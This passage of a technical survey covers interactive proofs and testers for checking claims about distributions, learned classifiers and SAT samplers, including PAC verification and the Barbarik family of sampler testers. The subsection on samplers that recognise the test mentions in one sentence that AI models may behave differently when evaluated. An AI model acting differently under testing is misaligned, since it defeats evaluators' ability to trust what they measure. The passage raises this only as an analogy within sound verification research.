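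Goldreich and Rothblum then attach an arbitrary extra bit to each point, which makes D harder to learn but no harder to test. They also replace the single polynomial with many smaller ones. For each of its samples, the verifier names the polynomial that should contain it, and the prover sends only that polynomial. With a million polynomials of degree 40 over a field of a million elements, learning takes on the order of a trillion samples. The tester and the honest prover each need on the order of 40 million, ignoring the dependence on accuracy, and the verifier still needs only 44.

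Goldreich and Rothblum themselves call these properties unnatural. The prover needs only a modest sample, because the sample determines the polynomials, which in turn determine all the points that could occur. The lower bound doesn't apply because its proof renames the outcomes at random, which would destroy the polynomial structure.

Farness is a more natural exception. In the guessing game, the honest prover has to know which outcomes have probabilities above 1/N. Goldreich and colleagues show that the honest prover needs fewer samples if the verifier draws more. If the verifier draws t samples, for t up to about √N, the prover needs about N/t, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

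The verifier sends a mixture of samples from D and uniform draws, and the prover reports how often each outcome occurs in its own sample. Suppose N = 2^40, D is uniform on half the domain, and the verifier sends 5,000 outcomes of each kind. If the prover has 11 billion samples, or 1% of N, it finds about 100 matches for the samples from D and about 50 for the uniform draws. If D is uniform on the whole domain, the prover can invent matches but can't direct them to the samples from D. The verifier also rejects implausibly high counts for a single outcome, so the prover can't put all its invented matches on one guess.

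The lower-bound proof doesn't work for farness either. If D is uniform on all N outcomes, the larger distribution Q is at distance 1/4 from uniform. Q is therefore far from uniform even though D isn't, so a verifier that accepts Q is correct.

An honest prover needs about N/√t samples from each of two unknown distributions to prove that they are far apart. If the verifier draws 100 times as many samples, the prover still needs a tenth as many as before, compared with a hundredth when one of the distributions is known to be uniform.

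### What an honest analyst must collect

The table compares the number of samples needed to find an answer with the number needed to prove it. It omits the dependence on accuracy, and the last two columns also omit logarithmic factors.

| Claim | Tester without a prover | Verifier | Honest analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is uniform on an unknown set | N^(2/3) | √N | N |
| The k-collision probability is near its minimum (k of 3 or more) | N^(1−1/k) | √N | N |
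| D has a large support, or is close to uniform | N / log N | √N | N |
| D is far from uniform | √N | t, up to √N | N/t |
| Two distributions are far apart | N^(2/3) | t, up to N^(2/3) | N/√t |

For the first three claims, an honest analyst has to collect enough data to learn essentially the whole distribution. Even for farness, proving a finding to someone with little data takes much more data than discovering it. With N = 2^40, an analyst can discover that D is far from uniform with on the order of a million samples, but in the example the analyst needs 11 billion to convince a customer who draws 5,000.

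The analyst can use the N samples for more than one proof. In the argument system, the verifier draws from D only to check that the committed description is accurate. It can then check further claims about the same distribution against that description without drawing more samples.

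## The claim that a learned classifier is close to the best available

Suppose a company has a large set of purchase records and, instead of selling the records, sells a classifier learned from them. The classifier is a program that predicts from a purchase record whether the buyer will return the product. The company claims that the classifier is wrong on 3% of purchases and that no other classifier of the same kind does much better.

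The customer can check the figure of 3% without the company's help. A fresh record whose outcome the customer knows is a labelled example, and the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong is an estimate of its error. As with any single event, 18,445 examples are enough for a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. (Claims of very small error rates need sharper bounds.)

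The claim about other classifiers is harder to check because it covers all of them. If buyers return only 3% of products, a program that always predicts "no return" is wrong on 3% of purchases, and a good classifier might do far better. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. Whether the buyer should accept depends on what other models could achieve.

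### Agnostic learning and PAC verification

Let D now be a distribution of labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1. The error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) differs from y. The parties agree on a class of classifiers, and opt is the lowest error of any classifier in that class. Agnostic learning means finding a classifier with error at most opt + ε, without assuming that the class contains a good one.

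The number of examples needed for learning depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that output 1 whenever a number reaches some threshold has d = 1. It can label a single number either way, but none of its classifiers outputs 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. Agnostic learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, which is enough to estimate the errors of all classifiers in the class at once.

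Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. At the end of the conversation, the verifier either rejects or outputs a classifier:

- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a classifier with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
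- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a classifier with a larger error with probability at most δ.

The honest prover must be efficient too, so it has to learn from data instead of knowing D in advance.

If the parties know that some classifier in the class makes no errors, opt is zero, and the verifier only needs to measure the error of the proposed classifier. Otherwise the verifier also needs evidence that opt is not much lower than that error. A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program correctly doesn't provide this evidence, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. The company may have used skewed data, or a correctly run program may still have produced a poor classifier.

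### Showing that every rival makes mistakes

Suppose each classifier in the class predicts that a product will be returned if its price is at or above some threshold. The prover names two prices, a and b, with a no higher than b. It claims that 10% of all purchases cost less than a and were returned, and that another 10% cost b or more and were kept. A threshold below a is wrong about all those kept products, and any other threshold is wrong about all those returned products. If the claim is true, every classifier in the class therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the verifier only has to estimate two probabilities to check it.

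Such a certificate can understate opt by a factor of 2. If the labels are fair coin flips, every threshold has an error of 50%, but the best certificate splits the purchases at the median price and proves only that opt is at least 25%. The verifier can then be sure only that the proposed classifier's error is at most about twice opt.

Learning one threshold is easy, so the certificate doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider classifiers made up of d thresholds, such as one for each of d products. The prover sends d certificates, and the verifier tests all the stated probabilities together, as it would test a full description of a distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about √d examples, while learning takes about d, even if an error of twice opt is acceptable, and so does estimating opt without a prover. For a million products,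 the verifier needs on the order of 1,000 examples instead of a million.

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) avoids the factor of 2 for classifiers that answer 1 if a number lies in one of d intervals. The prover divides the number line into cells that each contain a fraction ε/d of the data, and states how common each label is in each cell. The d intervals have 2d endpoints, so they cut through at most 2d cells, which contain at most 2ε of the data. Moving every endpoint to the edge of its cell therefore changes the error by at most 2ε. The verifier tests the prover's figures against its own examples, then uses those figures to compute the best intervals. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the verifier needs on the order of 32,000 examples, compared with a million for learning. The bound on the number of examples the honest prover needs is more than ten trillion,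 ignoring constants.

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that no class allows more than a quadratic saving in d. The proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Here opt is 1/2 if every example's label is a fresh fair coin flip, and 0 if each input has a fixed label chosen at random in advance. The verifier can't distinguish these cases until an input appears twice, which takes on the order of √d examples. A prover can't help, because the verifier could simulate the honest prover for coin-flip labels, as in the argument about uniformity. Shafer gives the current form of the bound as √d/ε².

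For some classes, verification takes about as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class from about d² inputs and a random collection of classifiers that each answer 0 on exactly half of them. If every true label is 1, a classifier's error is the probability of the half on which it answers 0, so the verifier has to find a classifier for which this probability is close to the lowest in the collection. This takes on the order of d examples, however much the prover knows. The result applies only if the verifier must choose a classifier from the class, because otherwise it could answer 1 every time.

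### Finding a hidden parity

A prover may also have a better kind of access to the data. With query access, it can choose any input and learn its label, for instance by running an experiment, while the verifier gets only random examples.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and a function f determines the label of each. The parity of a set T of positions is the sum of the bits at those positions, modulo 2. The Fourier coefficient of f at T is the share of inputs on which f agrees with this parity, minus the share on which it disagrees. There are 2^n coefficients, and their squares add up to 1.

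For n = 3, let f be the parity of positions 1 and 3, except that f(111) is 1 instead of 0. f agrees with this parity on seven of eight inputs, so the coefficient at {1, 3} is 0.75. The other seven coefficients are each 0.25 or −0.25.

If the verifier knows which coefficients are large, it can estimate them from random examples and approximate f by a weighted sum of the corresponding parities. Including a few unnecessary sets does no harm, because the verifier will find that their coefficients are small. But if a large coefficient is missing, the result may be far worse than the best available. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find a parity from random examples when some labels are wrong, so for large n the verifier can't find missing sets by itself.

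The Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses queries to find all the large coefficients. To decide whether position i belongs to T, it takes a string x whose parity over T is known, flips bit i, and queries the label of the new string. If f agrees with the parity on the new string, this label differs from the parity of x exactly when i belongs to T.

In the example, the string 011 has parity 1. Flipping bit 2 gives 001, which has label 1, so the algorithm correctly concludes that position 2 is not in T. But flipping bit 1 gives 111, where f is wrong, so the algorithm wrongly concludes that position 1 is not in T either. A majority vote over many strings corrects such mistakes.

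The algorithm doesn't know T, so it picks k random strings and tries all 2^k combinations of parities for them. The correct combination also gives the parity of every sum of these strings, because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. So k strings provide 2^k − 1 votes on each position.

In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover answers the queries:

1. The verifier takes k random examples, secretly picks a position, and flips the bit at that position in each example.
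2. It replaces the flipped strings with k other strings that have the same set of possible sums, chosen at random, and sends these to the prover.
3. For every sum and every position, the prover states the label of the string obtained by flipping the bit at that position.
4. For the secret position, these strings include the verifier's original examples. The verifier rejects if any of their labels is wrong. Otherwise it runs the algorithm on the prover's answers.

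The prover doesn't know which answers the verifier can check. Let τ be the size of the smallest coefficient the verifier wants to find. If the prover lies about at most a τ/4 fraction of the strings for each position, the algorithm still finds all the large coefficients at least half the time. If the prover lies about a larger fraction for some position, the verifier picks that position with probability 1/n and then catches a lie with probability at least τ/4.

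The verifier repeats this until both kinds of failure are unlikely. For n = 100, τ = 0.5 and an error probability of 1%, the proof requires 5,322 runs with 16 examples each, about 85,000 in total. The prover has to answer about 35 billion queries, far fewer than the 2^100 possible inputs. The verifier's final classifier is close to the best function with few nonzero coefficients, a class that includes many small decision trees.

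### Hiding known labels among the queries

Goldwasser and colleagues also use hidden examples when unlabelled inputs are easy to get but labels are hard to get. Suppose each input has one correct label, and the verifier asks the prover to label a million inputs. If the verifier has mixed in, at random, 459 examples whose labels it already knows, a prover who mislabels 1% of the inputs has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. The verifier can then learn from the prover's labels.

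*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) combines hidden examples with a different test for missing coefficients, so that the number of examples no longer depends on n. The prover names the sets with large coefficients. The verifier randomly divides all 2^n sets into groups, so that each group probably contains at most one set with a large coefficient. It then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each group.

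Small coefficients add almost nothing to a sum of fourth powers. If a group has one coefficient of 0.5 and a hundred of 0.05, the squares add up to 0.5, half of it from the small coefficients. The fourth powers add up to about 0.063, and the fourth root of this sum is 0.501. The verifier can therefore estimate the largest coefficient in a group without knowing which set it belongs to, and compare this estimate with the coefficient of the set that the prover named.

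The estimate requires labels for strings the verifier chooses. Each string is uniformly random on its own, but together they follow a pattern, so the verifier can build the pattern around one of its random labeled examples and ask the prover for all the labels. With Q queries, it catches a single lie with probability 1/Q, so it repeats the test about Q times.

Gur and colleagues use the same approach for functions that depend on only k of the n bits. The verifier needs on the order of 2^k examples, up to factors that depend on k and ε, however large n is.

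If the honest prover has unlimited computing power, on the order of 1/ε labelled examples are enough for any class and any distribution of inputs. This doesn't contradict the √d bound, because Gur and colleagues assume that a function determines the labels, which rules out the coin-flip labels used to prove that bound. But the honest prover may have to search the entire class, and Gur and colleagues consider the problem trivial unless the honest prover has to be efficient.

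### Testing only what affects the error

The protocol for intervals doesn't verify where the data lie within a cell, because this hardly affects the classifiers' errors. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* extends this idea to other classes. It compares two distributions by their fooling distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in a limited class. Total variation distance is the same measure taken over all events.

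The two measures can differ greatly. A distribution that is uniform on a random half of 2^40 numbers has a total variation distance of 1/2 from the uniform distribution on all of them. But every interval has nearly the same probability under both, so their fooling distance for intervals is close to zero.

In a verification protocol, the prover sends a full description D′ of the labelled data, along with a classifier it claims is nearly the best in the class. The verifier uses its examples to test whether the true distribution D is close to D′ in fooling distance, where the events are the mistakes of each classifier in the class. If the two are close, every classifier in the class has nearly the same error under both distributions. The verifier can then use D′ to estimate the errors of the other classifiers without further examples.

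This works for any distribution of inputs, as long as the verifier has a test for whatever description the prover sends. The paper shows that a test for events defined by the inputs alone can be converted into one that also accounts for the labels. For k intervals, the verifier then needs on the order of √k/ε² examples, which matches the lower bound. With 10,000 intervals and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples instead of 32,000.

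For k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, the bound is k^(6/7) times logarithmic factors and a large power of 1/ε. When k is a million, k^(6/7) is only about seven times smaller than k, so the other factors outweigh the saving. The paper also doesn't limit the length of the prover's message.

A narrower converse applies to verification protocols that are sound for every distribution but only have to accept honest provers when the inputs follow one particular distribution. Such a protocol yields a test of whether the labels are fair coin flips or some classifier in the class can predict them. The tester simulates an honest prover for coin-flip labels and checks whether the resulting classifier has error near 1/2.

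This gives a lower bound that depends on how well the class can fit noise. Suppose someone draws m random inputs and labels them with coin flips. If the best classifier in the class typically beats chance on them by more than a certain multiple of ε, verification takes at least on the order of √m examples. This bound depends on the distribution of inputs, unlike one based on the VC dimension.

### Quantum learners

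According to Gur and colleagues, earlier work extended PAC verification to a classical verifier that checks the results of a quantum agnostic learner. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) studies more generally when a verifier with limited resources benefits from a prover with better ones.

One example is a quantum system that is either in a completely random state or in an unknown pure state, which has no such randomness. Someone who can measure two copies together can tell which it is with a constant number of copies, but someone who must measure each copy separately needs on the order of √d copies, where d is the dimension of the system. For 40 qubits, √d is about a million.

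If the parties can exchange only classical messages, a prover with more quantum memory can't reduce this number. The verifier knows the completely random state in advance, so it can simulate an honest prover for that state, as it can for the uniform distribution. Caro and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to most learning and testing problems in which quantum memory is useful. If the parties can exchange quantum states, however, some protocols do help. In some of these, the verifier disguises its copies and sends them to the prover, which carries out the joint measurement without knowing what it is measuring.

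### Whose data the verifier uses

All these guarantees assume that the verifier's examples come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. A classifier that a customer checks against last year's purchases may still perform badly on next year's. It may also perform badly for a second customer who relies on the first customer's check but has different buyers.

The choice of distribution also matters for claims about how a classifier behaves, such as the claim that a higher price never makes it less likely to predict a return. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) treats a classifier's answers to all N possible inputs as one long string. The verifier can look up any answer and draw inputs from an unknown distribution, and deviations from the claimed property are weighted by the probability of the inputs where they occur. For properties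 that a shallow circuit can check, about √N lookups, samples and bits of communication are enough if the permitted deviation is at least about 1/√N.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a way for each user to check a classifier against their own data without contacting the company. It applies to learning algorithms that use the data only through averages, such as the average error or the direction in which a small change to the classifier would reduce that error. The company publishes the classifier together with all the averages the algorithm used. A user reruns the algorithm with the published values to find out what each one is an average of, then checks the values against their own examples.

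Checking takes far fewer examples than learning, because a learner's later questions depend on its earlier answers. Reusing the same data for such questions can cause overfitting, and answering k of them safely takes on the order of √k/τ² examples, where τ is the permitted error. Once the answers are published, all the questions are fixed, and on the order of (log k)/τ² examples are enough. For a million questions and τ = 0.01, the company needs on the order of 10 million examples. A user needs about 87,500 by Hoeffding's inequality, less than five times as many as for a single question.

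If the user accepts, the classifier is as good for the user's data as one the algorithm could have learned from that data, even if the company used different data. For algorithms that make no random choices, this holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. For some randomized algorithms, Ngo and Kim need to assume an idealized hash function and a limit on the prover's computing power.

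This guarantee differs from being close to the best in a class. Mutreja and Shafer had already proposed comparing a classifier with the output of a specific algorithm, because many practical algorithms are not proven to come close to opt. If an algorithm of this kind guaranteed closeness to opt, the lower bound of √d/ε² examples would also apply to its certificate. With τ close to ε, log k would then have to be at least on the order of √d. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the algorithm would need about 2^100 questions.

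## The claim that a SAT sampler is close to uniform

A customer can check a classifier by running it on inputs they choose, and the same freedom helps to check a SAT sampler, a program that draws random solutions (satisfying assignments) of a formula. *High-Throughput SAT Sampling* (2025) names verifying hardware designs as an important use. Engineers write the rules for valid inputs as a formula and run the design on random solutions. If the sampler hardly ever produces certain solutions, bugs that only those solutions trigger may go unnoticed.

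Ideally, a SAT sampler returns every solution with equal probability. Samplers with a proven guarantee tend to be slow, and many others rely on heuristics. Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Samplers is Easy* that heuristic samplers come without any analysis of the distribution they produce.

Looking at a SAT sampler's output isn't enough to check that it is close to uniform. Chakraborty and Meel report in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (2019) that most benchmark formulas have more than 2^50 solutions. A test that looks for repeated solutions needs on the order of 2^25 (33 million) samples for 2^50 solutions and about 35 trillion for 2^90, which would take over a thousand years at a thousand samples per second. In 2018, Rafael Dutra and colleagues compared three samplers using tens of thousands of samples from each and couldn't tell them apart, though they warned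 that the test was unreliable with so few samples. Among 50,000 samples from 2^50 equally likely solutions, the chance of even one repeat is about one in a million.

### Drawing from a chosen subset

*On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2013) explains conditional sampling with a lottery machine that mixes N numbered balls and releases one. A verifier could run the machine with all the balls and look for repeats, which takes about √N runs. The verifier could also put in only a chosen set S of the balls. If a ball's chances depend only on its own physical characteristics, the machine then draws from the original distribution D restricted to S, releasing each ball x in S with probability D(x)/D(S).

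Clément Canonne, Dana Ron and Rocco Servedio independently proposed the same model. Both groups showed that the number of conditional samples needed to test uniformity depends on the required accuracy but not on N. Chakraborty and colleagues also showed that every label-invariant property can be tested with a number of samples polynomial in log N, while some other properties require on the order of N. The number for uniformity is independent of N only if the verifier chooses its sets in response to earlier draws. If it fixes them all in advance, the number must grow at least as fast as log log N.

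In pairwise conditional sampling, S contains only two outcomes, x and y, and a restricted draw gives x with probability D(x)/(D(x) + D(y)).

### The two-point test

Suppose the verifier also has a trusted source of uniformly random solutions. It can then test a sampler as follows:

1. It draws a solution σ₁ from the sampler and a solution σ₂ from the trusted source.
2. It restricts the sampler to these two solutions and draws many times.
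3. It rejects if σ₁ comes up clearly more than half the time.

If the sampler is uniform, each restricted draw is a fair coin flip between σ₁ and σ₂. If it produces only half of the solutions, σ₂ is in the other half with probability 1/2, in which case every restricted draw gives σ₁.

Detecting a less extreme bias takes more draws. Suppose half of the solutions are three times as likely as the other half, so the sampler is at distance 1/4 from uniform. In each round, σ₁ is one of the likelier solutions with probability 3/4, and σ₂ is one of the less likely ones with probability 1/2. Both happen with probability 3/8, and σ₁ then comes up in 75% of restricted draws on average. If the verifier makes 222 restricted draws per round and rejects when σ₁ comes up in more than 62.5% of them, the probability of each kind of error is below 1% after ten rounds. This takes 2,220 restricted draws in total,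 whether the formula has a thousand solutions or 2^90.

The test needs one solution from each source. If the verifier took both from a sampler that never returns half of the formula's solutions, it would see only pairs from the other half, which look fair. If it took both from the trusted source, it could miss a sampler that returns one particular solution half the time, because the trusted source would almost never produce that solution.

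### Restricting a sampler by rewriting the formula

A SAT sampler has no setting that restricts it to two solutions, but it accepts any formula as input. Chakraborty and Meel's tool, Barbarik, therefore gives it a new formula whose solutions all match σ₁ or σ₂ on the original variables.

The earlier example, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃), has the solutions 100, 101, 011 and 111. If the two draws are 100 and 011, the new formula contains the original one and the condition that x₁x₂x₃ is 100 or 011. This alone would leave two solutions, so Barbarik adds new variables, for instance a₁ to a₄ with the condition "a₁ and (a₂ or (a₃ and a₄))", which five settings satisfy. Each of the two old solutions can be combined with any of the five, so the new formula has ten solutions. A uniform sampler returns 100 on the original variables half the time.

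Conditions of this type, called chain formulas, can have any desired number of solutions. Barbarik links them to variables on which σ₁ and σ₂ differ and randomizes the construction, so that a sampler can't easily predict the new formula.

A sampler can be far from uniform because many solutions are slightly too likely or because a few are much too likely. Barbarik tests for both by first checking a small number of pairs with many draws each, then larger numbers of pairs with fewer draws each. The total number of samples grows at most as the fourth power of 1/(η − ε), ignoring logarithmic factors. A sampler is guaranteed a good chance of passing if its relative error on every solution is at most ε, and Barbarik should reject it if its total variation distance from uniform is at least η/2.

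### Three samplers and 101 formulas

Chakraborty and Meel tested the three samplers that Dutra and colleagues had compared. UniGen2 uses random hash functions, as approximate counters do, and has a proven guarantee. SearchTreeSampler and Quicksampler are heuristic. SPUR, a sampler designed to be exactly uniform, was the trusted source. The 101 formulas came from circuit verification, program synthesis and similar tasks, and each had up to 2^90 solutions.

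On all 101 formulas, Barbarik accepted UniGen2 and rejected the other two samplers. Each acceptance took 1,729,750 samples, because Barbarik accepts only after completing every round. Each rejection took about 250 samples.

The settings were ε = 0.6 and η = 0.9, with an error probability of at most 10%. Barbarik should accept if every solution's probability is within 60% of the uniform value, and reject if the total variation distance from uniform is at least 0.45. It may accept a sampler that never produces 40% of the solutions and samples the rest uniformly, since the distance is then only 0.4. UniGen2's proof gives a weaker guarantee than the 60% tolerance, so its test results suggest that it is more uniform than the proof shows.

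The trusted sampler supplies only one solution per pair, and the sampler under test supplies all the restricted draws, so a user can check a fast sampler against a slow uniform one and then use the fast one. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) warns that Barbarik's verdicts are unreliable if the trusted sampler isn't uniform. It also reports that Barbarik and a different kind of test seem to disagree about one sampler, Smarch.

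### Weighted solutions

Many applications need some solutions to be more likely than others. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extends the test to samplers that should draw each solution with probability proportional to a given weight. If σ₁ has weight 3 and σ₂ has weight 1, a correct sampler returns σ₁ in 75% of the restricted draws. The paper's tool, Barbarik2, rejects the sampler if σ₁ comes up much more often than that.

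Testing a sampler takes many more samples when the weights are very unequal. If σ₂ has a million times the weight of σ₁, a correct sampler returns σ₁ about once in a million draws, and it takes millions of draws to notice that a faulty one returns it twice as often. The worst-case number of samples grows with the square of the largest ratio between two weights. In Meel and colleagues' 72 benchmarks, this ratio reached about 10^11.

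Barbarik2 accepted the weighted version of UniGen on all 35 formulas that this sampler could handle. It rejected the weighted version of Quicksampler on 68 of the 72 formulas and accepted it on four. It rejected SearchTreeSampler on 62, accepted it on seven and timed out on three. Most tests used far fewer samples than the worst-case bound. On one formula where the bound was 6 × 10^27 samples, Barbarik2 rejected Quicksampler after 4,627. But the settings guaranteed a likely rejection only at a total variation distance of 0.8 or more from the target distribution, so a sampler that never produced three quarters of a set of equally weighted solutions could have passed.

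*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) reduced the worst case from exponential to roughly linear in the number of variables n. Its tester, Barbarik3, sorts solutions into buckets, each covering a factor of two in probability. It checks that the sampler returns solutions from each bucket as often as it should, which takes on the order of n samples because there are about n buckets. It then compares two solutions only if they are in the same bucket. Given such a pair, a correct sampler returns each solution between a third and two thirds of the time.

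On 87 formulas from practical applications, with a limit of 100 million samples and 16 hours per test, Barbarik3 always finished and Barbarik2 finished 16 times. In the 15 examples that Pote and Meel list in their main text, Barbarik3 needed between 30,000 and 125,000 samples and always rejected. On one of these, which has seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted the same sampler after 24 million samples. Neither verdict is necessarily an error, because a test may accept or reject a sampler that is neither close to the target nor far from it. Barbarik3 requires a wider gap between the thresholds for "close" and "far" than Barbarik2 does, and in these experiments its guarantee of rejection applied only at distances above 0.9.

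Barbarik3 needs the exact probability that each solution should have. Pote and Meel get it from WAPS, a program that compiles the formula into a structure like the AND–OR graphs used for exact counting. A certificate like the one Bryant and colleagues developed could in principle show that such a graph matches the formula, which would reduce the need to trust the reference sampler.

### Restricting some variables, or the program itself

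*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) restricts the sampler differently, by fixing some of the variables. This works for any problem that becomes a smaller problem of the same kind when a variable is fixed, as SAT does. The probability of a solution is the probability that x₁ has its value, times the probability that x₂ has its value given x₁, and so on for all n variables. The verifier can estimate each of these probabilities by fixing the earlier variables and sampling. The paper's tool, CubeProbe, estimates the sampler's total variation distance from a known distribution with about n² restricted samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

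*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lachesis, the newest tester in this line, for programs that generate random whole numbers. Lachesis edits the program to restrict its output to an interval. For example, a common generator for the geometric distribution picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and transforms it. If each value k should have probability 2^−k, the outputs 3 and 4 come from values of U between 0.75 and 0.9375. Restricting U to this range gives 3 twice as often as 4, as it should.

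To estimate the probability of a number x, Lachesis starts with the whole range and draws from it. It then shrinks the range to an interval around x with the draw at its edge, and repeats this until only x is left. Each draw multiplies the remaining probability by a random factor between 0 and 1, so the average number of draws before the last one is ln(1/D(x)). For a probability of one in a million, that is about 14. Averaging over 1,400 runs, or about 20,000 draws, gives an estimate with a typical error of 10%, whereas counting how often x appears would take 100 million samples. (The calculation is exact only for continuous distributions, so Lachesis smooths the distribution first, which takes extra draws.)

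Comparing such estimates with the correct probabilities gives the distance between the two distributions. The number of draws needed depends on how smooth the distributions are, not directly on the size of the domain, so the method also works for infinitely many outcomes. In tests on generators for the binomial distribution, Lachesis was on average more than 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested Lachesis on correct generators and on versions with altered constants. Its results were correct for almost all settings, and it accepted two Poisson generators in which the changes were harmless.

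### Samplers that recognize the test

Barbarik and Barbarik2 assume that when a sampler is given a rewritten formula, its draws follow its distribution on the original formula, restricted to σ₁ and σ₂. Meel and colleagues call this property subquery consistency and write that nobody knows how to test for it.

A sampler can easily violate it. Suppose a program lists up to 10,000 solutions of any formula it receives and returns one of them at random. With Barbarik2's settings, a rewritten formula has 8,190 solutions, so the program lists them all, samples uniformly, and passes the two-point test for uniformity. But on a formula with 2^90 solutions, it can return only the 10,000 it listed, and its distance from uniform is almost 1. A programmer could write it this way for speed, without intending to deceive anyone. Checking the ordinary draws for repeats would expose this program, but not one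 that spread its draws over 2^60 of the 2^90 solutions.

Rejections don't depend on the assumption. A sampler that is close to uniform on every formula is also close to uniform on the rewritten ones, so it passes with high probability. A rejection is therefore strong evidence that the sampler is not close to uniform on all formulas. Barbarik also outputs the rewritten formula that led to the rejection, so anyone can run the sampler on it and count the results. An acceptance is evidence about the original formula only if the assumption holds.

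Chakraborty and Meel regard the many rejections as support for the assumption, since a sampler that behaved well on rewritten formulas would have passed. But these results concern only the samplers that failed. There is a separate proof for UniGen2, but the test is the only evidence for a heuristic sampler that passes.

Golia and colleagues developed the sampler CMSGen with Barbarik as a guide, and Barbarik accepted it on all their test formulas. A year later, *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022) presented ScalBarbarik, which uses computationally hard problems and gives a graded result instead of just accepting or rejecting. ScalBarbarik did not accept CMSGen as close to uniform. Evaluators of AI models face a similar difficulty when a model behaves differently during testing.

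Editing the program, as Lachesis does, makes this problem less likely because the verifier can read the code and prove that the edit has the intended effect. This proof requires full access to the code, and the output must depend on the random numbers in a simple enough way. Access to the code isn't enough to establish the output distribution, since computing it exactly is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

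### Pairwise queries with a prover

To check uniformity, the verifier can use the trusted source to find solutions that the sampler neglects. Pairwise queries alone are much less helpful for checking claims such as a stated entropy or support size. Some label-invariant properties require N^(1/3) queries, which is about a million for N = 2^60. The protocol of Biswas and colleagues uses a prover to reduce this to a number polynomial in log N. Without a prover, the verifier could achieve this by restricting D to larger sets, so the prover makes up for the limit of two outcomes per query.

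As in the protocols that use only samples, the verifier tries to learn the histogram of D, which has only about (log N)/τ buckets for an accuracy of τ. About (log N)/τ² samples would be enough if the verifier knew the bucket of each one, so it sends its samples to the prover, which claims a bucket for each. The verifier then uses pairwise draws to check these claims against each other. If the prover claims that x is four times as likely as y, draws from {x, y} should give x 80% of the time.

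However, a prover can pass all these checks by shifting every outcome by the same number of buckets. Suppose D is uniform over 2^40 of the 2^60 outcomes, but the prover claims it is uniform over 2^50 and so states a probability of 2^−50 for every sample instead of 2^−40. The ratio between any two samples' probabilities is 1 in both cases, so pairwise comparisons can't reveal the lie, even though it overstates the entropy by 10 bits. The verifier also won't see repeated samples unless it draws about a million.

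The attack fails if the verifier knows the probability of a single outcome, called an anchor. The verifier can multiply that probability by the measured ratios to get the probability of every other sample. One anchor is enough only if all outcomes are similarly likely, because comparing two outcomes whose probabilities differ by a factor of a million takes about a million queries. The prover therefore names an anchor for every bucket that holds a significant share of the probability.

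### Checking an anchor

The prover could lie about the anchors too, so the verifier turns each stated probability into a claim about the size of a set. It draws samples and uses pairwise queries to find what share of them are about as likely as the anchor. If this share is a quarter and the prover states a probability of 2^−50, the prover is claiming that there are about 2^48 such outcomes, when a true probability of 2^−40 would mean there are only about 2^38.

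D is nearly uniform on this set, so checking the set's size is like checking the support size of a uniform distribution. For a claimed size of up to about √N, the prover can list the members. If the prover leaves out many members, a few samples will probably include one that isn't on the list. If it adds many false members, the verifier can pick a random member of the list and compare it with a genuine sample using pairwise draws, in which an impossible outcome never comes up.

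Larger sets have too many outcomes to list, so the verifier uses outcomes picked at random from the whole domain. Suppose again that D is uniform over either 2^40 or 2^50 of the 2^60 outcomes.

- To catch a prover who claims 2^50 when the truth is 2^40, the verifier sends 4,096 random outcomes and asks for one that D can produce. It checks the answer with pairwise queries. If the claim is true, a suitable outcome exists with probability 98%. If it is false, one exists with probability below 0.5%.
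- To catch a prover who claims 2^40 when the truth is 2^50, the verifier hides one sample from D among 10,000 random outcomes and asks which one it is. If the claim is true, the sample is almost always the only outcome that D can produce, so the prover recognizes it. If it is false, there are about ten others, and the prover guesses correctly only about 10% of the time.

As in the earlier protocols for set sizes, only the proof that the set is small depends on a secret random member. The full protocol repeats the tests to reduce the error and also handles sets whose members have only roughly equal probabilities.

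The prover removes most of the queries, but the communication still grows like √N. For N = 2^60, a list of √N outcomes takes about eight gigabytes. For assignments to 200 variables, √N is 2^100, so the protocol can't replace the trusted source in tests of SAT samplers with that many variables.

The protocol also assumes that the conditional draws are genuine. A company that sells purchase records could answer requests such as "draw from these two record types", but then it would control the draws meant to expose its lies. The customer would need someone else to hold the data and answer the queries. With a SAT sampler, the verifier can create the restriction itself by rewriting the formula, but the draws are genuine only if the sampler is subquery consistent.

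## The claim that a quantum device sampled from a given random circuit

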